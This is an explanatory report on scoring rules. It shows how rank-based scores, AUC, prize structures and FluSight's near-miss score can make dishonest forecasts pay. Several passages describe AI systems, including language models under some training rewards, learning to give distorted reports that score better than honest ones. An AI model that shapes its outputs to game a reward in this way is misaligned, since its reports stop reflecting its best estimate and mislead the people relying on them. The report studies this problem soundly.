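# Why scoring rules built on rankings reward dishonest forecasts, from people and from AI systems

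## Scoring rules, honest forecasts and two uses of rankings

A scoring rule is a function that turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare weather models, forecasting websites use them to rank and pay their users, and machine-learning researchers use them as training objectives. The forecast is usually a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain. One wet day cannot show whether 70% was the right figure, so people average scores over many forecasts.

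According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the American meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In 1956 John McCarthy clearly stated the condition that such a rule has to meet, and rules that meet it are called "proper". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit that word to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952.

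Rankings are used in forecasting in two ways, and either can defeat Brier's aim by making it profitable to report something one does not believe. Some contests ask forecasters to predict a ranking, such as which AI labs will come first, second and third on a leaderboard. Others ask for ordinary probabilities but rank the forecasters and pay only those at the top.

### Expected scores and properness

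A forecaster believes that the answer to a yes/no question will be yes with probability p, and reports a probability q. The expected score of the report is p times the score it earns if the answer is yes, plus (1 − p) times the score it earns if the answer is no. A scoring rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a better expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Under an improper rule, there is at least one p for which a different report has a better expected score. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, while Waghmare and Ziegel treat them as penalties, but the theory is the same. In this report, higher scores are better unless they are called penalties.

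Brier's rule is the penalty (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For someone who believes 80%, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which rearranges to 0.16 + (q − 0.8)². The 0.16 comes from the uncertainty of the event and stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. The other term is zero only when q = 0.8, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting 80%. The same algebra works for any other belief, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

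Another rule sounds just as fair. It sets your score equal to the probability you gave to what happened. If your belief is 80% and you report q, your expected score is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1. The table compares both rules with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened.

| Report, given a belief of 80% | Expected probability given to what happened | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log score |
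|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.170 | −0.53 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.170 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.196 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.200 | minus infinity |

The rules differ in how raising the report by one percentage point changes the score. Under the simple rule, it always adds 0.01 if the answer is yes and subtracts 0.01 if it is no, so someone who thinks yes is four times as likely as no should keep raising the report until it reaches 100%. Under the Brier score, the gain shrinks as the report nears 100% while the possible loss grows, and for someone who believes the chance is 80%, the expected gain and expected loss balance at 80%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a large forecasting website, gives a similar example with a fair die. A forecaster who knows the chance of rolling a six is about 17% has an expected score of 0.72 under the simple rule for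 reporting 17%, and 0.80 for reporting 5%. Under the log score, the honest report has the higher expected score, at −0.45 against −0.54.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, because any bowl-shaped curve gives one. On a graph with the belief p on the horizontal axis, the expected score for any fixed report is a straight line, since it is a weighted average of two fixed numbers. To build a rule from the curve, we let the score line for each report q be the tangent to the curve at q. The curve lies above all its tangents and meets each one at a single point, so at belief p the highest line is the one for the report p, and honesty earns the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general version for forecasts over any set of outcomes. They also prove the converse, that apart from some technical exceptions every proper rule comes from a convex curve in this way. For the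 Brier score with its sign reversed, the curve is −p(1 − p). For the simple rule, the upper edge of the lines is a V instead of a bowl. The lines for 0% and 100% form the V, and the line for any other report touches it only at the bottom, where the belief is 50% and all reports earn the same.

Properness determines the best report for a given belief, but not which of two mistaken forecasters is better. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing; another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gets the better log score, having put more probability on the actual result. The first gets a slightly better Brier score, which for several outcomes adds up the squared errors on all of them, because the second forecaster's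 45% on a draw was a large error. Both rules are strictly proper, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements about imperfect forecasters can persist even with unlimited data.

### A short forecast needs a target

A single probability fully describes a person's belief about a yes/no question. Many other forecasts report only part of a belief. Someone asked for one number, one date or one ordering has to report a particular feature of what they believe, and the question should specify which one. That feature is called the target, or, in statistics, a functional.

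Suppose someone thinks a new model has a 60% chance of adding nothing to a lab's test score and a 40% chance of adding 10 points. The mean of this belief is 4 points and its median is 0. The best single number to report is 4 if the penalty is the squared error and 0 if it is the absolute error. So squared error is proper for the mean but not the median, and absolute error is proper for the median but not the mean. Scoring a single number is closely related to scoring a whole distribution. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that proper rules for whole distributions have much the same mathematical form as the scores that are proper for a mean.

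For a yes/no event, the simple rule from the table gives a score of one minus the absolute loss |y − q|, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a piece of teaching material, lists alongside the Brier and log penalties. The rule therefore works well for forecasts of the median of a yes/no variable, which is 1 whenever yes is more likely than no. Someone can safely use it to ask which answer is more likely, but not to ask for a probability.

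Orders have the same ambiguity. Suppose three labs, A, B and C, compete on a capability leaderboard, and a forecaster must predict their order some weeks ahead. The forecaster gives A-B-C a probability of 40%, B-C-A 35% and C-B-A 25%, and neglects the other three possible orders. The most likely order is A-B-C, and A is also the lab most likely to come first. Yet B has a 60% chance of finishing ahead of A, and so does C. Ranked by average place, the labs are B (1.65), C (2.15) and A (2.20). A forecaster asked only to "rank the labs" could honestly answer A-B-C or B-C-A.

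Real leaderboards are about this unsettled. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. If A is Google, B is Anthropic and C is OpenAI, each ranked by its best model, the order was B-C-A when the firm launched version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026. A day later, Google's newest model took first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

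| Date (2026) | A: Google | B: Anthropic | C: OpenAI | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | B-C-A |
| 28 October | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | A-B-C |
| 17 November | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | about 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | B-C-A |
| 18 November | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | about 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | B-C-A |

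The 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 62 because it scored five points higher than its predecessor, which had 57. The last row adds another Google release. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), that release took third place and did not change the order of the labs.

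The order changed twice in three weeks, which would be reason enough for modest probabilities, and the margins were also small. On 28 October all three labs were within two points of each other, and Gemini 4 Carbon's score moved from 59 to 60 between the October and November posts, a shift as large as its original lead. Google had also opened Carbon only to selected users at that point, so a contest would have needed a rule on whether it counted. On 28 October nobody had good reason to be nearly certain of the order in mid-November, but forecasters can't express that uncertainty in an order forecast, which is a single ranking with no probabilities attached.

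### Rankings in the forecast and rankings in the reward

The organiser of a contest on the three labs might accept only order forecasts and award points for how well each matches the final table. Whether honesty is the best strategy then depends on whether the points reward the kind of order the organiser asks for. If the organiser asks for the most likely order but the points favour the order by average place, the forecaster above should submit B-C-A despite believing that A-B-C is most likely. This incentive would exist even with only one entrant.

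A different organiser might ask for a probability for each of the six orders, apply the Brier score, and give the whole prize to whoever has the best total. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the entrants care about the prize rather than the score. MacKay explains that a linear function of a proper score is still proper, while a nonlinear one generally is not. A winner-take-all prize is a step function of the score, so it is nonlinear. For the same reason, a weather forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the Brier score, with no threshold.

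Forecasters who trail late in such a contest have reason to report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, while the leader is tempted to report more cautious ones. MacKay's department at the University of York holds prediction contests for football tournaments. MacKay, who won the first one, in 2010, was ahead with a few games to go and protected the lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than those calculated for the remaining matches. MacKay noticed that they almost exactly matched the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

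Comparing forecasters with each other does not in itself reward dishonest forecasts. The Peer score on Metaculus is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. One person's forecast cannot change the others' log scores, so subtracting their average does not change which forecast is best for that person to report. The site's tournament prizes are less clear-cut because they are not linear in the scores. Each forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, or zero if the sum is negative. Metaculus describes this method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. That seems right for someone whose total is well above zero, since one question then changes the total only a little and the prize is nearly linear over that small range, but it seems less certain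 for someone near zero.

Meteorologists met a similar problem with skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. They rescale because some places have more predictable weather than others. But the divisor includes the reference forecast's score on the same events, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the result is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier version, Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

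Either use of rankings can cause problems on its own. If the organiser pays every entrant in proportion to points for a submitted order, the only danger is that the points don't match the target. The York contest took probabilities and scored them properly, so its weakness was the prize. An office pool that collects orders, counts correct places and gives one trophy has both problems, and fixing one leaves the other. If the organiser replaces the trophy with proportional payments, the same order still earns the most points. Someone in fifth place may still gamble for the trophy if the pool only switches to Brier-scored probabilities.

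### What "dishonest" means for a person and for a model

A person's forecast is dishonest, in the ordinary sense, when the distribution they quote differs from the one that represents their actual beliefs, a distinction made in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014). Dishonesty is separate from inaccuracy, since an honest forecaster can be badly wrong and an exaggerated forecast often favors the outcome that occurs. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), about a score from the FluSight influenza forecasting contests, applies the same standard by requiring that someone who believes one distribution never expect to earn more by submitting another. This sense of dishonesty also fits any AI system that reads a contest's prize rules and chooses its report to suit them.

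A model in training may learn to give dishonest forecasts without ever holding one belief and reporting another. Suppose 1,000 training questions look alike to the model and the answer to 800 of them is yes. The best estimate its information supports is 80%. Training adjusts the model's parameters in whichever direction improves the score. If training minimizes the Brier penalty, the model's report on such questions will settle near 80%. If training minimizes absolute loss, the report will drift to 100%. For a trained model, then, "dishonest" means that the reward pushes reports away from the best estimate the model's information supports, and it implies no intent.

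The mathematics is the same in both cases, except that the frequencies in the data replace the forecaster's belief. According to *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026), a model gets the best expected score under a strictly proper rule only when its distribution matches that of the data. Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a statistical model, amounts to minimizing the log penalty, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also prefers strictly proper rules when no human is involved, such as when a program selects a model's parameters.

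However, showing that a forecast is dishonest takes different evidence for a person than for an AI system. For a person, one needs some evidence of what they privately believed, such as a forecast made before the prize was offered. A trained model may provide no such evidence, and its forecasts can also be too high or too low because it had too little data or is a weak model. The cleanest test is to train the same model twice on the same questions, changing only the reward.

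## Calculated incentives: scores for a predicted order

A score rewards the predicted order that has the best expected score under the forecaster's own belief. Finding that order takes only arithmetic, not an experiment. Three labs can finish in only six orders, so the calculation is short.

Suppose a forecaster gives the order A-B-C a 60% chance and B-C-A a 40% chance, and rules out the other four orders. B finishes ahead of C in both, so the forecaster is unsure only about whether A comes first or last.

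### Exact matches, leaders and top groups

The strictest score, exact match, gives one point for getting the whole order right and zero otherwise. The expected score of an order is then its probability, so exact match rewards forecasting the most likely order, which is A-B-C. A forecast that swaps two neighbours scores zero, just like one that reverses the whole order. Ten labs can finish in 3,628,800 orders, and even the most likely one may have a chance well under 1%. Nearly every entrant would score zero, and it would take a great many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

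Some contests score only the forecast of first place. If naming the eventual leader earns one point, the best choice is the lab most likely to come first, here A with 60%. The forecaster's confidence doesn't affect the points, so someone who is 99% sure of A gives the same answer as someone who puts A at 34% and the other two at 33% each.

A looser score gives credit for finding the best K items in any order, which Werner (2020), in *A review on instance ranking problems in statistical learning*, calls "weak" ranking. If the score counts how many of the K named items finish in the top K, its expected value is the sum of their chances of finishing there, so the forecaster maximizes it by naming the K items with the highest chances. The result can depend heavily on K. In a ten-item example from Werner, the predicted top four includes three of the true top four, and the predicted top five includes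 all of the true top five, so the same ranking scores 75% when K is four and 100% when K is five.

### Counting pairs

The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. A-B-C and B-C-A have a distance of 2 because they order A and B differently, and also A and C. Many people know the measure in its rescaled form, Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. According to Werner, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau)/2 when there are no ties. This conversion is linear, so both versions reward the same order.

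The expected Kendall distance is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that the pair finishes in the opposite order to the forecast. For the forecast A-B-C, that probability is 0.4 for A ahead of B, 0.4 for A ahead of C and 0 for B ahead of C, a total of 0.8. For B-A-C the terms are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, a total of 1.0. The total for B-C-A is 1.2. The order with the fewest expected pairwise errors scores best, and for this belief it is A-B-C, which also scores best under exact match.

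With many items, that order can be hard to find because the pairs can't be ordered independently. Placing A above B and B above C forces A above C. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) states that minimizing this kind of pairwise loss is computationally intractable in general, so machine-learning researchers train ranking models on smoother substitutes. The paper proves that many common substitutes are inconsistent, even when the data contain little noise. This means that a model can minimize the substitute perfectly, with unlimited data, and still not minimize the pairwise errors. A model trained this way may therefore submit an order that neither its developers nor a contest's organiser intended.

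### Squared and absolute displacement

Spearman's rank correlation compares places instead of pairs. For n items it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's forecast place and its actual place, and the sum is over all items. For three items this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/4. The correlation is 1 for a perfect forecast and −1 for a reversed one.

Spearman's correlation rewards forecasts that order items by their mean places. If f is an item's forecast place and x is its actual place, then d² = f² + x² − 2fx. Every forecast uses each place once, so the f² terms always sum to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, as do the x² terms. Only the sum of the products fx depends on the forecast. On average, that sum equals the sum of each forecast place times the item's mean place. It is largest when the item with the lowest mean gets place 1, the next lowest gets place 2, and so on, because swapping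 any two items that are out of this order would raise it.

For the forecaster with the 60/40 belief, the mean places are 1.6 for B, 1.8 for A and 2.6 for C. Predicting B-A-C, an order the forecaster is certain will not happen, gives the highest expected correlation, 0.5, compared with 0.4 for A-B-C.

This happens because squaring penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. The only possible outcomes here are A-B-C and B-C-A. If the forecaster submits A-B-C and the outcome is B-C-A, then A is two places out and contributes 4 to a total of 6, and the correlation is −0.5. B-A-C is one swap of neighbours away from each outcome, so it scores 0.5 whichever one occurs. This hedge has the highest expected score when the chance of A-B-C is between one third and two thirds.

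Spearman's footrule penalizes a forecast by the sum of |d|, the same differences without squaring. Here too we can handle one item at a time. From a place table, which gives the probability that each item finishes in each place, we can calculate how far an item will finish, on average, from any given place. The footrule rewards the order with the smallest total of these average distances. For the 60/40 belief that is A-B-C again, since a miss by two places now adds only twice the penalty of a miss by one.

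| Order submitted (belief: 60% A-B-C, 40% B-C-A) | Chance of exact match | Expected Kendall distance | Expected Spearman correlation | Expected footrule penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 60% | **0.8** | 0.4 | **1.6** |
| B-A-C | 0% | 1.0 | **0.5** | 2.0 |
| B-C-A | 40% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| A-C-B | 0% | 1.8 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| C-B-A | 0% | 2.2 | −0.4 | 3.2 |
| C-A-B | 0% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |

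Kendall distance and the footrule can also reward impossible orders, as Spearman's correlation does. Suppose a forecaster ranking four labs gives a one-third chance each to B-A-C-D, A-C-B-D and A-B-D-C. A-B-C-D has no chance of occurring, but it is one swap of neighbours away from each possible order, while the possible orders are two swaps from each other. Its expected Kendall distance is therefore 1, compared with 1.33 for each possible order, and a lower distance is better. The footrule and Spearman's correlation also favour A-B-C-D.

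### Beliefs that divide the scores

Under the 60/40 belief, only Spearman's correlation rewards an order other than the most likely one. Spearman's correlation and the Kendall distance both do so under a belief close to the earlier one about the leaderboard, with 40% on A-B-C, 30% on B-C-A and 30% on C-B-A. A comes either first or last, so B and C each have a 60% chance of beating A, and B has a 70% chance of beating C. The Kendall distance rewards B-C-A, which has 1.1 expected errors against 1.5 for A-B-C. Spearman's correlation also rewards B-C-A, because the mean places are 1.7 for B, 2.1 for C and 2.2 for A. If the contest asks for the top two labs, the forecaster maximizes the expected score by naming B and C and leaving out A, the lab most likely to finish first.

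For this belief, the footrule has no single best order. If we could place each item separately, the best position for each would be its median, which is third for A and second for both B and C, so either B or C has to move up to first. Moving either one adds 0.4 to the expected penalty, so B-C-A and C-B-A tie at 2.2. Shifting one percentage point of probability from B-C-A to C-B-A breaks the tie, and the footrule then rewards C-B-A, even though the forecaster still gives B a 69% chance of finishing ahead of C.

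| Score | What it counts | What it rewards | Best for 60% A-B-C, 40% B-C-A | Best for 40% A-B-C, 30% B-C-A, 30% C-B-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The whole order, right or wrong | Most likely order | A-B-C | A-B-C |
| Leader | First place only | Likeliest leader | A | A |
| Top two | Named items that finish in the top two | Items likeliest to finish there | A and B | B and C |
| Kendall distance | Pairs in the wrong order | Fewest expected pairwise errors | A-B-C | B-C-A |
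| Spearman correlation | Squared displacement | Order of mean places | B-A-C | B-C-A |
| Spearman footrule | Absolute displacement | Least expected displacement | A-B-C | B-C-A or C-B-A |

Pairwise beliefs can also run in a circle. If A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each have a one-third chance, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with a two-thirds chance each. No order agrees with all three. On Kendall distance, the three orders that could occur tie with 1.33 expected errors each, and the other three have 1.67. Every lab is equally likely to finish in every place, so all six orders have the same expected score under Spearman's correlation, and likewise under the footrule.

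Voting theorists have long known this pattern as a Condorcet cycle, with shares of voters in place of a forecaster's probabilities. Duchi and colleagues draw on the same tradition when they combine many partial rankings into one. Spearman's correlation rewards the order that a Borda count would produce, in which candidates earn points for each place on a ballot, while the Kendall distance corresponds to John Kemeny's voting method. The difference between the two scores is thus an old disagreement about what a group's ranking should be, applied to one forecaster's probabilities.

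A very small change of belief breaks the tie. If the forecaster raises A-B-C to 34% and lowers the other two to 33% each, A-B-C alone has the lowest expected Kendall distance. That order puts A above C, although the forecaster thinks C has a 66% chance of beating A. Anyone who reads the submitted order as a list of pairwise judgements will misread the forecaster's view of A and C, though the forecaster is not at fault.

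Ties in the outcome cause a different problem. If two labs tie on a leaderboard that rounds its scores, two orders are equally correct, and a forecaster who expected the tie cannot report it in a strict order. *Elicitability of Instance and Object Ranking* shows that in such cases no score for a single order can make one report uniquely best. The paper proposes letting forecasters submit ties and treating every arrangement of ranks and ties as a separate category.

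### Credit for near misses

An organiser who wants more than an order can ask for probabilities, such as the chance that lab A finishes first, second or third. The ordinary log score uses only the probability given to the place where A finishes, which can seem harsh on a forecaster who was one place out. The organiser might instead take the logarithm of the total probability within one place of the outcome, but the score is then no longer proper.

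Suppose a forecaster thinks A will finish first with 45% probability, second with 10% and third with 45%. If the forecaster reports this honestly and A finishes first, the near-miss score adds the 45% on first place to the 10% on second and gives ln 0.55, or about −0.60. The score is the same if A finishes third. If A finishes second, all three probabilities count and the score is 0. The expected score is therefore 0.9 × ln 0.55, or about −0.54. The forecaster can do better by claiming to be certain that A will finish second, the place they think least likely. Every outcome is within one place of second, so the score is always 0, the best possible. Under the ordinary log score, that false report has an expected score of minus infinity, while the honest report's is about −0.95.

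If a score for a predicted order rewards ranking by mean place and the organiser hasn't told forecasters, the only problem may be a badly worded question. Here the organiser has explicitly asked for a probability for each place, but the score rewards something else.

### The FluSight dispute

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave near-miss credit for several years in FluSight, its influenza forecasting contest. The contest has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. In its earlier form, teams submitted weekly probabilities for the start of the flu season, the week and height of its peak, and the level of flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead, measured as the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms.

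Evaluation was qualitative in the first season. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz and colleagues, 2019), the organisers introduced the log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the 2015–16 contest. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) gives the modified formula, which is the logarithm of the total probability assigned to the correct bin and the bins just above and below it. In an example from CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* page, a team gives 20%, 30% and 10% to weeks 44, 45 and 46 as the start of the season. The season starts in week 45, so the team scores ln 0.6, or −0.51. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (Osthus and colleagues, 2017) points out that a forecast gets a perfect score of 0 if all its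 probability lies on the correct bin or its immediate neighbours. A team could therefore get a perfect score while giving the correct week no chance.

The organisers made the change because a health official may not care whether the peak comes in week 5 or week 6, and because the CDC revises its illness figures after first publishing them, which can change a score based on one narrow bin. In the multibin log score, the version that the statistician Johannes Bracher examined, the window was one week on either side for timing and five bins, or half a percentage point, on either side for illness levels.

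Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, which elaborates on a letter in *PNAS*, shows that the multibin score of a forecast equals, apart from a constant, the ordinary log score of a blurred version of that forecast. The blurring spreads the probability of each bin equally over that bin and its neighbours within the window. Since the ordinary log score is proper, a forecaster wants the blurred forecast to match what they believe, and so has an incentive to submit a forecast sharper than their belief.

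The sharper forecast can differ greatly from what the forecaster believes. In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster gives week 4 a one-third chance of being the peak and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 a one-sixth chance each. The best report puts 50% on week 3, 50% on week 5 and nothing on week 4, the most likely week, which raises the expected score from −0.64 to −0.46. Another forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance and the later weeks progressively less, but should put about 91% on week 3. An official using either report would plan for the wrong week.

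Bracher also tested the strategy on real national forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted for the United States in 2016–17. Bracher treated each submitted forecast as the team's true belief, calculated the report that would have maximized the team's expected score, and scored both against what happened. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven quantities.

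| Quantity forecast | Average score as submitted | Average score after hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Illness level, 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Illness level, 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Illness level, 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Illness level, 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Week the season starts | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Height of the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

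The largest gain, from −0.30 to −0.19, raises the geometric mean of the probability within the window from about 74% to 83%. The forecasts behind it consist of spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thinks would be of little use to health experts. The test covers one team in one season, but the hedging used only the team's own forecasts and the scoring formula, with no knowledge of the outcomes.

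Bracher notes that an earlier assessment of the contests, by Nicholas Reich and colleagues, had already called the score improper. At least one team had acted on this. In *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) used the ordinary log score, citing its properness, to set the weights in their combined model and for most internal evaluation. Reich and seven co-authors, among them the CDC's Matthew Biggerstaff, replied to Bracher's letter in *PNAS*. Their title, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, indicates that they valued the score for being easy to interpret in public health. Bracher had proposed evaluating forecasts with a proper score and reporting more readable measures alongside it.

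The CDC dropped the near-miss window starting with the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the decision to Bracher's letter and the reply. By 2021 the two sides were writing together. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), with Reich as the last author, acknowledges that the multibin score was easier for practitioners to interpret and lists its impropriety as the disadvantage.

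They also found a smaller fault in the replacement. FluSight set a floor of −10 on the log score, so that a single event to which a team had given zero probability would not drag its average down to minus infinity. This floor makes the log score improper too. A forecaster who reports zero for a very unlikely bin can move that bin's probability to the others, and the worst possible score is −10. Doing so raises the expected score if the forecaster thinks the bin has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance. This incentive is tiny compared with the reward for moving 91% of the probability to the wrong week.

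*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that when the contest resumed in 2021–22, teams forecast hospital admissions, and the main measure was the weighted interval score. Teams give ranges that they expect to contain the outcome with stated probabilities. The penalty for each range is its width plus, if the outcome falls outside it, a multiple of the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. For an 80% range, the multiple is ten. The final score combines these penalties with the absolute error of the team's median forecast.

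This score is proper, and it gives credit for near misses. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one centred near 60 and the other near 80. The first gets a slightly better log score because its wider spread gives 190 a little more probability. The second gets a better weighted interval score, with a penalty of 88 against 104, because it was closer. So the organisers' wish to reward closeness was reasonable, but it did not require an improper score. For ordered categories such as finishing places, the ranked probability score works similarly.

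### What the arithmetic leaves open

Whether an order score is improper depends on the target the organiser names. If the organiser asks for the order of mean places, B-A-C is an honest answer, even though that order cannot happen, and Spearman's correlation is a sound score. Exact match, the Kendall distance and the footrule are equally sound for their own targets.

The case against the multibin score is stronger, because FluSight asked for probabilities and its audience read them as probabilities. Readers could undo the hedging in some of Bracher's examples by blurring the submissions, if every team hedged perfectly. But this fails for the forecaster who put 91% on week 3, because no report blurs exactly into that forecaster's belief. It would also distort the forecast of any team that had been honest.

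Calculation also cannot show whether forecasters notice that a dishonest forecast can raise their expected score. The gain may be small, as with the 0.1 of expected correlation in the 60/40 example, and finding it takes a formula and some effort. Bracher strongly doubts that any FluSight team gamed the score on purpose. However, teams commonly tune their models on past seasons to get the best value of the contest's own measure, and Bracher warns that this could produce hedged forecasts without the modellers realizing it. In *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, Osthus (2022), a FluSight competitor, describes forecasting challenges as "powerful incentivization engines" and says that teams build models to maximize the evaluation score.

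People who answer for themselves may respond less to these incentives. In laboratory experiments on reporting beliefs by the economists Healy and Kagel, most participants told the truth even under a payment scheme in which honesty was not the best strategy. Their chat messages contained very little evidence of manipulation. Healy and Kagel attributed the misreports on hard questions to confusion and mistakes.

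## Calculated incentives: AUC, NDCG and accuracy on leaderboards

When three labs compete on a leaderboard, the final table ranks them, so an organiser can compare a forecast with it place by place. Many ranked forecasts have no final ranking to compare with. A bank may rank loans by risk of default, but each loan then either defaults or doesn't. An honest list of this kind ranks events from the one the forecaster thinks most likely to the one they think least likely. Two common scores for such lists, AUC and NDCG, divide by a number that depends on the outcome, which can make a dishonest list the best one to submit.

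### AUC and why contests use it

An event is positive if it happens and negative if it doesn't. AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive event ranks higher, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect list, 0 for a reversed one and 0.5 for a list that ties everything. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of positives above a cut-off against the share of negatives above it, as the cut-off moves down the list. The area under this curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

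AUC suits contests because entrants can use any method that produces an order, even one whose scores are not probabilities, as Byrne (2016) points out in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*. But AUC cannot show whether stated probabilities are accurate, because a forecaster who halves every probability keeps the same order and therefore the same AUC. So AUC can at most be proper for the order of the probabilities, and Byrne proves that in general it is not proper even for that.

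The proof is a counterexample with four events. The forecaster thinks only three outcomes are possible: events 1 and 2 together, event 3 alone, or event 4 alone.

| What happens | Belief | Positive-negative pairs | AUC of the honest list (1 and 2 tied, then 3, then 4) | AUC of the dishonest list (3, then 1 and 2 tied, then 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Event 3 alone | 7/16 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
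| Event 4 alone | 1/16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUC | | | 31/48 | **33/48** |

Events 1 and 2 each have a 1/2 chance of happening and event 3 has a 7/16 chance, so an honest forecaster ranks event 3 below them. Ranking it first instead raises the expected AUC from 31/48 to 33/48.

### Dividing by the number of pairs

Moving event 3 to the top puts two more pairs in the wrong order if events 1 and 2 happen, and two more in the right order if only event 3 happens. The first case is more likely, so on average the move reduces the number of correctly ordered pairs. But the first case has four pairs and the second has three, so each pair is worth 1/4 of a point in the first case and 1/3 in the second. The expected loss is 1/2 × 2/4 = 12/48 and the expected gain is 7/16 × 2/3 = 14/48, so the move raises the expected score.

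Dividing a score by a number that depends on the outcome has the same effect on the forecaster's choice as changing the forecaster's belief. We get the altered belief by dividing each outcome's probability by that outcome's number and rescaling the results to add up to one. If the undivided score is proper, the forecaster does best by giving the report that would be honest under the altered belief. In Byrne's example, the altered probabilities are 43% for events 1 and 2, 50% for event 3 and 7% for event 4, so event 3 becomes the most likely. Skill scores in meteorology have the same fault, as do some rewards for training language models and prizes paid as shares of a pot.

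The undivided count of correctly ordered pairs is strictly proper for the order, except that events the forecaster thinks equally likely can go in either order. In the example, the honest list gets 2.44 pairs right on average and the dishonest one 2.31. In general, ranking event A above event B, compared with the reverse order, gains a pair when only A happens and loses one when only B happens. The expected gain is A's probability minus B's, because the chance that both happen is part of each probability and cancels. A should therefore go higher whenever it is more likely, however the two events are related. This also means that pairwise comparisons can't form a cycle, as they can for finishing orders.

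Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, had found the same thing four years earlier for programs that rank an item's possible labels. They allow any weight that depends on the true set of labels, and note that researchers typically use one divided by the number of pairs. The best list then sorts labels by their weighted probabilities, or by their unweighted probabilities if the weights are equal.

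### When AUC is proper

Byrne proves that AUC is strictly proper for the order if the forecaster knows in advance how many events will be positive, because the divisor is then a constant. The contest website Kaggle met this condition in a challenge where entrants ranked 8,960 possible links in a social network and knew that exactly half were real.

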